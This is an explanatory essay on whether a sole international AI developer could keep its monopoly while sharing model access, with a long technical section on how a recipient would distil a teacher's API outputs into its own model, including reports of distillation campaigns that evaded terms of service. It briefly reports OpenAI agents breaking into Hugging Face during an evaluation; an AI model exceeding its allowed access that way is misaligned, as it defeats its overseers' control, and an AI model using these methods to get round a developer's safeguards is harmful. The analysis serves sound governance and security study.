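# Distillation from shared model outputs and the exclusivity of an international AI monopoly

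## A single permitted AI developer and the training of models on other models' outputs

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The method also works across organisations, because anyone who can question a model and save its answers has material for training a student. Some companies have accused competitors of distilling their models this way.

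Some AI governance proposals would have one international body develop the most advanced AI while everyone else abstains, mainly so that the work can go slowly enough to be safe. None of these proposals has been implemented. Most promise that the body will share the benefits with the world, partly out of fairness and partly because countries need a reason to sign. If the body keeps that promise by letting outsiders use its models, they can collect the outputs and train their own models on them, a process called distillation. Whether the monopoly survives depends on how good those models become and what the body can do about them.

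### Proposals for a single developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the plainest version of a single permitted developer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to train models above a set amount of computing, and a global moratorium would make such training illegal anywhere else. The three suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) per training run. They judged this appropriate for the models of 2023 and expected to lower it as better algorithms got more ability out of the same computing. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs on their territory, check one another's enforcement and, over time, control the trade in specialised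 AI chips. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would remain unrestricted.

The paper gives less detail on who would be in charge. A treaty would create the consortium, powerful states such as the US and China might champion it, and all other nations could join, but the paper specifies no voting rule. Hausenloy and colleagues distinguish broad participation in the moratorium from narrow participation in the most advanced research, so a typical member would receive benefits without access to the laboratory. The first benefits would be scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Once MAGIC has checked these results for safety, sharing them with another country costs almost nothing. If general-purpose systems later prove safe enough, member states might deploy them and would then need to divide the economic gains.

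The proposal leaves open the form in which member states would receive those systems, and the choice is difficult. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on the same idea, describes MAGIC as the world's only AGI project, with closed-off facilities and an isolated network. A model on an isolated network can still solve problems for its owners, but it cannot serve the public in a hundred countries unless some channel carries questions in and answers out.

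*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk from AI, proposes prohibition first and an international laboratory later. In the first phase, countries would pass laws meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, for 20 years. The measures include licences for large models and a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. Read broadly, that ban could cover distillation. The second phase would add international institutions, including a joint research project called GUARD, so that rivalry between states does not cause the restrictions to collapse. Humanity would work towards transformative AI under human control only in the third phase. A separate ControlAI brief sets the threshold for a training licence at 10²⁵ FLOP.

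The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* does not settle who would govern GUARD or what it would distribute. The benefits it lists are aspirations, such as ending disease and extreme poverty. One reader commenting on the announcement suggested that GUARD could raise money as companies do, by selling stock and subscriptions to its models. Subscriptions are an obvious source of revenue, but they would give customers the outputs needed for distillation.

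*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of sharing. Its author calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base" and offers them so that others have something definite to criticise. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Members would train models above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the resulting model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. This ceiling is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, partly because training runs grew between 2023 and 2026 and partly because Forethought has a more modest aim. It asks for "at least a short-term monopoly" and would accept one that exists in practice but not in law.

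Nine countries would found the project: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, countries in good standing would divide 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would follow equity, except that companies that buy in would get no vote. The US could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and, in the note's main version, the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers that make it up) both count as major decisions, so the US could not open the project's models to the world without its allies' support.

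An outside country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train above the ceiling without permission and has not attacked members, by cyber means or otherwise. Countries in good standing get a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, promises that nobody will use AI against their sovereignty, and cheap but restricted access to whichever models the project has chosen to open. A country that loses its good standing loses all of this and can no longer take part in AI-related trade. Access to models is thus part of what countries receive for abstaining, so the states collecting the outputs would be those that had agreed not to build a frontier model themselves, some presumably with reluctance.

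Not every international AI project is a monopoly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing, researchers and data to compete with American and Chinese developers. Members would have guaranteed access to the resulting models, and nobody outside the partnership would have to stop developing AI. If an outsider distilled those models, the partnership would lose some of its advantage. For MAGIC or the Forethought project, such distillation would damage exclusivity, the central condition that nobody else has a model about as capable as the monopoly developer's.

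### What the body could share

"Sharing the benefits" can mean very different things, and most of them give a would-be copier nothing to work with. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sort the options by what changes hands. A sharer can pass on the resources for developing AI: computing power, technical talent, data, and information about training methods. It can give access to finished AI systems. Or it can distribute the financial proceeds, through cash transfers, equity in AI companies or a global fund. (Claire Dennis, the report's first author, also co-wrote the MAGIC proposal.)

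A dividend paid to a government contains no model outputs and reveals nothing about the model, though the government may spend it on AI access. The same is true of most resources. Chips and trained engineers make it easier to build a model, which is a separate problem for a monopoly, but neither transfers anything the monopoly developer's model has produced.

Data is a partial exception. Dennis and colleagues count synthetic data, which developers often generate with their own models, among the ingredients of modern training sets. A monopoly developer that donated such a dataset would give away model outputs already sorted for training. Dennis and colleagues expect companies to guard their most valuable datasets closely, and a monopoly developer would have stronger reasons to do so. It could also leave synthetic data out of what it donates.

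The developer cannot share access to a model while withholding its outputs, because the outputs are the service. The GovAI report lists three routes to access. A recipient can use a finished application, such as a chat service, use an API, which lets its own software send requests to a model on the developer's computers, or download the model. A recipient that downloads the model hardly needs distillation, because it already has the whole model. Applications and APIs provide only answers, but an API provides them in bulk and in a form that software can store.

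A cautious body might therefore prefer to share only money and discoveries. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, gives the main reason to share more. The essay sketches a "CERN for AI", a pooled civilian project named after the European physics laboratory, which would become the leading developer without, in this version, a ban on others. Brundage thinks it is neither realistic nor ethical for such a project to try to anticipate all the world's problems, so people elsewhere should be able to put their own problems to the most capable AI, perhaps with limits on how often. The plan then adds looser remote access to weaker versions, followed by weaker models in secure data centres abroad, and finally open release. Its closing step is to distribute "(distilled versions of) this intelligence around the world". Distillation in this plan is a way for the developer to share its AI while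 choosing what the student model learns and who gets it.

### How answers turn into another model

The models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's output is useful. Brundage describes them as "just a list of numbers", and anyone who has them can run the model without permission and can alter it. Developers who want to keep control therefore keep the weights to themselves and offer access to the model through an API. An exchange is one request through the API and its answer.

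Developers usually train models in stages. They first train a base model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of general text. Dennis and colleagues report that some of the largest known training sets exceed 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), roughly the content of 128 million books. A base model contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers turn it into an assistant through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller scale. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers supplied to it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many current models also write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. A developer can show this trace to users, shorten it or hide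 it.

In its simplest form, distillation is supervised fine-tuning on answers from another model, called the teacher. It takes little to begin, as an example shows.

A health ministry in a country in good standing receives API access to the monopoly developer's model. Its 2,000 officials use the model to draft letters, summarise medical research and repair the software behind hospital records, and each sends about 20 requests per working day. The ministry's IT department stores every exchange, as it does e-mail, because auditors may ask how a decision was made. Nobody at the ministry is thinking about training a model. After a year of 250 working days, the archive holds ten million exchanges. If an answer averages 500 words, that is about five billion words of the model's writing.

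These numbers are illustrative assumptions. Five billion words come to less than a two-thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens mentioned above, far too little to build a capable model from nothing. But a small technical team could instead download an existing base model and fine-tune it on the archive. Such models are available to anyone, and a moratorium on new training would not by itself erase the copies already in circulation. The student would probably handle the ministry's usual business much as the teacher does, but would have gained little on subjects that no official ever raised. If the monopoly developer later withdrew the ministry's access, the ministry would still have both the archive and the student.

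The monopoly developer routinely uses the same technique itself. Running a very large model for every request is expensive, so the developer has it answer many questions once, trains a smaller model on the answers, and serves the smaller model to most users. The developer also has advantages over any ministry. It can choose questions to suit the student model, read the complete reasoning traces, and look up the probability the teacher model assigned to each alternative word, whereas an outsider may see only the finished text.

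Training on a model's outputs differs from stealing its weights, though either may give a second party a capable model. A thief who steals the weights has the teacher model itself, with all its abilities, as soon as the file arrives. Training a student model takes time and computing power, and the student, which has its own weights, resembles the teacher only as far as the collected answers and the base model allow. However, the recipient doesn't need to break in to get those answers, because the monopoly developer delivers them through a channel it opened for that purpose.

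The security measures in the monopoly proposals are aimed at theft and leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues want hardware cut off from the internet, researchers working in separate compartments, background checks, and prison terms for disclosure. Forethought would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, two thirds of whom would have to consent to decryption. Its draft treaty defines a "secure" model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack, and that nobody can realistically alter into an unsafe one. A project could meet that definition while ministries on every continent trained other models on its outputs.

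The MAGIC paper comes close to this problem when it raises the concern that published methods for getting the same ability out of smaller models would let others make today's largest models much more powerful. It calls for vetting research before it goes even to signatory countries. But this vetting would cover only what the consortium's scientists write. A deployed model's answers would also leave the laboratory, in far greater numbers, and no one could vet them all in the same way.

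How much a student model harms exclusivity depends on how close it comes to the teacher on the abilities that matter and how long after the teacher it reaches the same level. A near-equivalent model is one close enough to defeat the purpose of having a single developer. A student that drafts the ministry's letters almost as well as the teacher does not threaten the treaty, but if the archive came from a research institute and the student could do AI research almost as well as the teacher, the student's owner would have the ability that the oversight clause in the Forethought draft is meant to keep from others.

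## Deciding what the monopoly has to keep to itself

The argument that sharing will undo the monopoly depends on several claims, and any of them could turn out to be false. As numbered premises, they are:

1. The monopoly's purposes require exclusivity.
2. Sharing the benefits gives many parties the model's outputs.
3. Those outputs are enough to train a near-equivalent model.
4. Some recipients have a motive to train one, and the means.
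5. Usage terms cannot stop them.

If all five hold, a monopoly that shares generously will not last.

### Evidence that would break the argument

The monopoly could share its benefits without spreading its model's outputs if countries accepted something else, such as money. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares, some with voting rights, in the company or companies that develop AGI. Bostrom thinks owning shares might make rival states slightly less eager to build their own AGI, but concedes that the stakes now available to them are far too small to make them stop. Other plans would give countries access to the model itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers two ways a joint project could do this. It could let users query the model directly through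 an API, or it could transfer the model to a licensed body in each participating state, which would adapt it and run an API for that country. Under the second option, each licensed body would also hold the weights.

The number of recipients matters because a single copy can end exclusivity. Suppose, as an illustration, that each recipient independently has a 2% chance per year of training a near-equivalent model. With ten recipients, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With a hundred, it is about 87%.

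To show that outputs are not enough, someone would have to train students on more and more of them and find that the students level off well short of the teacher on the abilities that matter. Existing distilled models cannot settle this. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a student's ability depends partly on how many outputs its maker obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* adds that developers often use outputs in several stages, for example to train a small specialised model that then prepares data for a larger one, which makes the teacher's exact contribution hard to isolate. A cleaner test would be to train two students from the same base model with equal computing power and give only one of them the teacher's answers.

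Companies have an obvious motive to copy. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI state in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that the companies involved develop models much faster and more cheaply. A state that had signed a treaty might have different reasons. Bostrom expects rivals such as China to fear that the host country will one day restrict exports of the best AI, and to run their own projects even if they own shares in the leading one. A country would have little motive to copy if it trusted its supply and stood to lose a lot by cheating, and it would be unable to copy if it could not get the computing power.

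Terms of service have a poor record when nothing backs them up. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies collected answers from its model Claude in violation of its terms. But a developer can add technical measures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports, on what it calls early evidence, that its newer measures reduce the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, the premise about terms is true but too weak to support the conclusion, because copiers would have to get enough data despite both terms and enforcement. They still might, since such a reduction would leave between 100,000 and a million out of ten million exchanges.

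The remaining claim is that the monopoly needs exclusivity. Whether it does depends on what the monopoly is for, since a head start might serve some purposes just as well.

### How much exclusivity each purpose needs

Forethought wants a monopoly for three reasons. The developer would have room to slow down, could choose which uses of AI to advance and which to ban, and could secure the weights more easily. A copy of the model may defeat one of these purposes but not another.

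Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI does much of the work of AI research and abilities grow very quickly. To pause for three months, a developer needs its nearest rival to be more than three months behind. A rival that has only last year's model would not prevent this. A second three-month pause requires another three months of lead, unless the developer has pulled ahead again since the first. Partly for this reason, Forethought would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

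Developers without a secure lead find it hard to stop development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary making the standard objection: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

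Closed models currently have a short lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download, at least in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These figures cover open-weight models regardless of how their makers trained them. A monopoly set up under present conditions would start with a lead of months, though a moratorium might well lengthen it.

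Banning a dangerous use requires secrecy only in that field, so copies that are good at translation or accounting do not undermine the ban. The ability behind the dangerous use has to stay exclusive for as long as it remains dangerous, because a lead of a few months would only postpone the harm. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, offers some evidence that selective secrecy can work. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. K3 averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading US models, and never took full control of its target, while the US models did so in 20 of the 41 cases.

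The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may lag at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as a US official alleged, those answers would have shown little advanced hacking. It is also possible that Moonshot simply had less computing power or put less work into hacking. The skill was not kept entirely secret, since K3 finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

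Forethought would also have the project favour uses with less commercial or military value over more tempting ones. Filters protect that choice less well, because a recipient with a generally capable copy could develop the postponed uses itself, even if it never asked the teacher about them.

Securing the weights comes closest to requiring that no rival exist. A single developer has fewer sites to guard, even if someone else trains a student model on its shared outputs. But Forethought wants strong security so that other states cannot steal a model and unsafely build more advanced systems from it. A state could do almost the same with a near-equivalent student stolen from a poorly guarded data centre. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise points to distillation through ordinary API access, which is less ambitious than theft but could still erase a substantial part of a leader's lead.

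A designer who only wants time to pause can therefore tolerate copies that arrive late enough, but MAGIC could not accept a good copy however late it arrived, because it would be the only permitted developer.

### A target that stands still

How much a late copy matters depends on what the developer has done in the meantime. Suppose the monopoly developer finishes a model in month 0 and shares it in month 6, and a recipient has a copy by month 10. The lag is ten months, because the developer kept the model to itself for six months and the recipient then spent four collecting its answers and training a student model on them.

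| Month | Recipient | Developer that makes a new generation every five months | Developer that pauses in month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No access | Finishes generation 1 | Finishes generation 1 |
| 5 | No access | Finishes generation 2 | Still has generation 1 |
| 6 | Can use generation 1 | Has generation 2 | Still has generation 1 |
| 10 | Has a copy of generation 1 | Finishes generation 3 | Still has generation 1 |

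When the copy appears, the developer that kept working is two generations ahead, but the developer that paused has nothing newer, so its only lead over the recipient is that the copy is worse than the original.

Four months is a plausible guess at the copying time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes that a new training run takes about three months. Collection can start at once. Anthropic saw one company, MiniMax, redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Two weeks is probably too short for the whole process. When the US science adviser accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 on Anthropic's Fable 5, the researcher Braden Hancock objected that Fable had been public only since 1 July, about two weeks before K3 came out (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The US agencies still maintain that Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable data for K3. Hancock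 and the agencies could both be right if Moonshot added the data to a model already in training.

A three-month pause would end well before the copy in the illustration arrived, so the modest version of Forethought's aim is still achievable. A long slowdown would give the copier time to catch up, even if work never stopped completely. If the developer made a new generation every 20 months and kept the same sharing schedule, it would have each new level to itself for ten months, and the copier would match it for the next ten.

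A monopoly meant to slow AI therefore gives copiers more time to catch up with its model. Answers collected from a model soon go out of date in a race, but during a long pause they stay current, and the recipient can keep collecting them and retraining the student model until it stops improving. The developer could restore some of its lead by sharing only an older model, though that model would be less useful to recipients.

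The lag figure alone does not distinguish a developer that paused from one that kept working. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 separates backward-looking from forward-looking gaps. In month 10, the backward-looking gap is ten months in both cases, because the developer reached the copy's level in month 0. Looking forward, the recipient needs another ten months to match generation 3 if the developer kept working, but has only the remaining shortfall to make up if the developer paused.

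Overtaking a paused developer would be harder. Epoch AI regards training on a rival's outputs mainly as a way to catch up. In a short forum post, the economist Whitfill describes how a follower might get further. If a leader uses each model to help build the next, a follower could use the latest model to build its successor without paying to develop the earlier generations. The follower would be using the model to do research as well as to produce training text. It would still need enough computing power for a very large training run, which the treaty is supposed to prevent.

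*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models the same contest between two economies. Imitation erodes the leader's advantage in some simulations, but in others the advantage compounds because AI speeds up AI research or because profits pay for more hardware. A monopoly developer that paused would give up the gains from faster research while others continued to imitate it.

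### The case for welcoming leaks

Some critics of concentrated AI would welcome leaks from a monopoly, because a single project could itself be dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project that develops AI while everyone else remains restricted, and warns that it could become powerful compared with any one signatory state. Forethought shares this worry, and its plan gives all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres in case the US tries to take over. If the kill switches failed, a copy of the AI held elsewhere would give the other members something to fall back on.

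Drawing on the conduct of today's companies, Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that an institution controlling access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the frontier's governor, and that "good intentions are not a governance system." In Sytsma's simulations, a follower's countermeasures work better while the gap is small, which is a reason to act early.

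Others object that access on the developer's terms is unfair. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, write that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that the countries of the Global Majority, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, want sovereignty and control over AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) similarly argues that closed models concentrate AI further when people can reach them only through APIs. A student model running on a health ministry's own computers would answer much of this objection, because no foreign body could withdraw it or read what officials ask it.

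In a law-school presentation, Guan supports "responsible distillation" that widens access and comes with safeguards. Guan draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks copyright law should treat training on other models' outputs as fair use, especially when the resulting models are open, because it helps break up monopolies.

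Withholding a model can also delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models two groups seeking a substitute for a withheld model. Sophisticated attackers may be able to steal, distil or buy one, while scattered defenders, such as the maintainers of public software, often lack those options. The baseline assumes that attackers need just over a year on average and defenders about 17 months. Under the model's formula, the chance of having a substitute within one year is 1 − e^(−0.95), or 61%, for attackers and 1 − e^(−0.70), or 50%, for defenders. Immediate release would raise both to 100%, so defenders would gain more.

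Commey does not conclude that release is better. Release would immediately give opportunistic attackers nearly the full capability of a model they have almost no other way to get, and nobody could recall the model.

Copies made by distillation are especially risky in this respect. Many of the safeguards on a shared model are outside the model, where the developer monitors and filters requests and bans abusers on its own computers. A student trained on the model's answers doesn't inherit these safeguards. It may learn to refuse some requests if its training data include refusals, but its owner can leave them out. Anthropic argues that copies are unlikely to keep the original's protections. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the government testers found that Kimi K3 helped to develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing. AISI warns that once an owner publishes the weights,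 users can remove any remaining safeguards and pass the model on.

The owner of a copy could build new safeguards, as Guan's version of distillation would require, but the monopoly developer could not force them to. Leakage is also a poor way to achieve fairness. It favours recipients with engineers and computing power, which the poorest countries lack, and among those recipients, the ones willing to break the agreement. A copy reaches everyone only if somebody publishes it, and then attackers get it too.

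Votes, shares and kill switches can restrain a developer without creating a second model, but only while the institution respects them. A treaty that prevents copying has to make these controls very hard to override, because its members will have no comparable model of their own if the project turns against them.

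## How a recipient would turn shared outputs into a model of its own

A recipient can build a comparable model without repeating the developer's work. It can download a base model, send a large set of requests to the shared model, save the answers, discard the bad ones, fine-tune the base model on the rest, and finish with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, describes these ordinary techniques in detail.

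### From base model to student

The base model determines the student's size and most of its general knowledge. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, whereas a fine-tuned model answers Paris. The base model can come from a different maker than the teacher. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained one of Meta's Llama models on answers from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, because they expected real copiers to mix model families too.

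The requests should resemble the work the recipient wants the student to do. Lambert reports that about a million requests can be enough to prepare a model for the later stages of training, and that returns diminish quickly after that. The health ministry in the earlier example has ten million requests on file, but many are for letters and summaries. To train a student to repair software well, the ministry would pick out the software requests and add more from public collections of programming problems.

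To collect answers, the recipient mostly just sends requests and stores the responses. It may ask for several answers to the same request, because it will discard some of them. It can check a mathematical answer against a known result and check a program by running it. Letters can't be checked this way, so a person or another model has to rate them. If the teacher gets a type of problem right 60% of the time and the recipient keeps only the right answers, the student trains on better work than the teacher's average. The Chinese company DeepSeek filtered its own model's answers this way when it made its reasoning model R1. It collected about 800,000 training examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems.

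During fine-tuning, the student predicts each saved answer one token at a time, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the teacher's actual next token more probable. The procedure doesn't train the student to predict the request, because the aim is to learn how to answer. It also makes smaller changes to the weights than the original training did. For OLMo 2, an openly documented model, the peak learning rate, which scales each change, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the original training and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning, thirty times smaller.

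The last step is reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning produced more accurate models than either method alone, so a capable recipient would probably use both.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the student is from what its maker wants. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the original form of distillation, in which the loss compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's.

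A model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each option i, such as each possible next word. It then converts the scores to probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here qᵢ is the teacher's probability for option i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the options j. T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose the teacher is continuing the sentence "Take the tablets with", and only three words are possible: "food" (70%), "water" (20%) and "milk" (10%). At T = 2 these probabilities become 52%, 28% and 20%. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature because very small probabilities otherwise have almost no effect on training.

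The student computes its own probabilities pᵢ at the same temperature. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets:

soft loss = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

If the student gives the three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the loss at T = 1 is 0.887, using natural logarithms. The lowest possible loss in this example is 0.802, which occurs only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The difference, 0.085, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

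Where the correct option c is known, the student can learn from that too:

total loss = (1 − α) T² × soft loss − α log p꜀

The last term uses the student's probability for the correct option at temperature 1. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and Hinton and colleagues got the best results when it was small. A higher temperature shrinks the corrections from the soft loss by a factor of about T², so the soft loss is multiplied by T² to compensate.

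The probabilities a teacher gives to wrong options carry a surprising amount of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a student to recognise handwritten digits but removed every 3 from its training images. The teacher's probabilities still indicated how much each remaining digit looked like a 3. The student at first answered "3" too rarely, but after the researchers adjusted the single number that caused this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

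### Why text alone is enough

An API that returns only text hides these probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, showed how to train without them. They were compressing translation models, and they wanted the student to match the teacher on whole sentences. For a request x, the ideal loss covers every answer the teacher could give:

full loss = −Σₖ q(aₖ | x) log p(aₖ | x)

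The sum runs over all possible answers aₖ. The teacher would write answer aₖ with probability q(aₖ | x), and the student with probability p(aₖ | x). Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of just 20 words. Kim and Rush therefore replaced it with a single answer a to which the teacher gives a high probability:

text loss = −log p(a | x) = −Σⱼ log p(wⱼ | x, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)

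The answer a consists of the tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, and the student predicts each token wⱼ from the request and the tokens before it. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's answer under the student. The teacher's probabilities no longer appear in it, so the recipient needs only the request, the answer and its own student to compute it. This is also the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning, so any fine-tuning software can do this kind of distillation.

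Training on one answer out of 10⁹⁴ can still work. It did in Kim and Rush's two translation tasks, even though the answer they used accounted on average for only 1.3% and 2.3% of the teacher's total probability. A footnote in their paper gives a better reason to rely on text. If the teacher picks its answers at random according to its own probabilities, the average text loss over many answers approaches the full loss. An API picks its answers in roughly this way, although its settings may favour the likelier ones.

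In the tablets example, the student's loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693, when the API returns "food", 1.204 when it returns "water" and 1.609 when it returns "milk". Over many requests, the API returns the three words about 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, so the average loss is 0.887, the same as when the student trains on the probabilities directly. Text therefore gives the student the same target as the probabilities, and more text gives a better estimate of it.

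The student learns most from words it did not expect. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) derives the size of the correction to the student's raw scores after each token. The square of that size is Σᵢ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p, where pᵢ is the student's probability for each possible token and p is its probability for the token the teacher wrote. This comes to 0.38 for "food" and 0.98 for the less expected "milk". Answers the student would have written anyway hardly change the student, which is another reason to choose requests carefully.

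*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, calls training on probabilities soft distillation and training on text hard distillation. Hard distillation is also called offline distillation because the teacher can generate all its answers beforehand, so the ministry could keep training from its archive after losing access.

### What a recipient loses without the probabilities

Training on text is less efficient than training on probabilities. In the tablets example, the probabilities show at once that "milk" is possible and half as likely as "water". A recipient that gets only text and sends the request ten times has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never seeing "milk". It can make up for this by collecting more exchanges, if the developer lets it.

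Training on the teacher's answers also gives the student no practice at continuing its own text, and this loss is harder to make up. In training, the student only continues text that the teacher began. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and it may never have seen examples of how to recover from them. Lambert cites a result from imitation learning in which the total error can grow with the square of the answer's length. The result does not carry over exactly to language models, but it explains why long tasks are a problem.

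The remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. A common signal for each token is

log q(wⱼ | x, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁) − log p(wⱼ | x, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)

For each token the student writes, the training signal is the natural log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. The signal is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did, and training then makes that token more likely. If the student writes "milk" after giving it a probability of 20%, and the teacher gives it 10%, the signal is −0.69 and training makes the word less likely. The method needs the teacher's probabilities. It often also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, which models from different makers may not do.

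A recipient can still use on-policy distillation among models it owns. It could train one student on the teacher's programming answers and another on the teacher's mathematical answers, then use both students as teachers for a final model. The recipient holds the weights of all three, so it can see their output probabilities. Several developers already combine specialist models this way, and according to Lambert, Kimi K3 had nine specialists.

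### Traces, grades and tasks

A teacher model can write reasoning traces as well as answers, grade the student's attempts, and produce tasks and test environments for the student to practise in.

Reasoning traces help because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. Suppose a clinic has 340 patients who each need three doses, and doses come in boxes of 24. The clinic needs 43 boxes. A student trained only on "43" has to learn to produce the answer without intermediate steps. A trace shows that 340 × 3 is 1,020, that 1,020 / 24 is 42.5, and that the clinic has to round up. Each step is easy to predict from the one before, and the student can use the same steps for a different clinic. The loss is the same as before, but the saved text now contains the trace followed by the answer. Developers of reasoning models typically hide the full trace, so training on traces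 depends on what the service reveals.

The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student generates several answers to each request, and the teacher scores them to provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. The recipient can give the teacher a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A typical rubric for a science question has 7 to 20 criteria and deducts points for common mistakes. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics. Because the scores apply to the student's own answers, they partly replace the token-by-token feedback that a text-only API withholds.

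To avoid paying for every grade, the recipient can have the teacher choose the better of two answers, collect many such comparisons, and train a smaller model to predict them. This reward model gives each answer a score r. The predicted probability that the teacher chooses answer a over answer b is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), so an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% predicted chance of being chosen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the teacher's actual choice. Once the reward model is trained, the recipient can use it to grade millions of attempts without sending anything to the monopoly developer.

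Creating tasks and environments is the least obvious use of shared outputs. An environment is a setting in which a model can act and a program can check the result. For software, it might be a copy of a hospital's records system with a known fault, plus tests that pass only when the fault is gone. Building thousands of these by hand is slow. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two Chinese companies that gave such work to Claude. Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi had it rebuild software developers' working environments from saved conversations.

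### How a student can pass its teacher

Imitation alone limits how good a student can become. The soft loss and the full loss are lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so perfect training would reproduce the teacher. Filtering raises this limit somewhat, because the student then imitates only the teacher's good answers, but it leaves nothing to train on for problems the teacher never solves.

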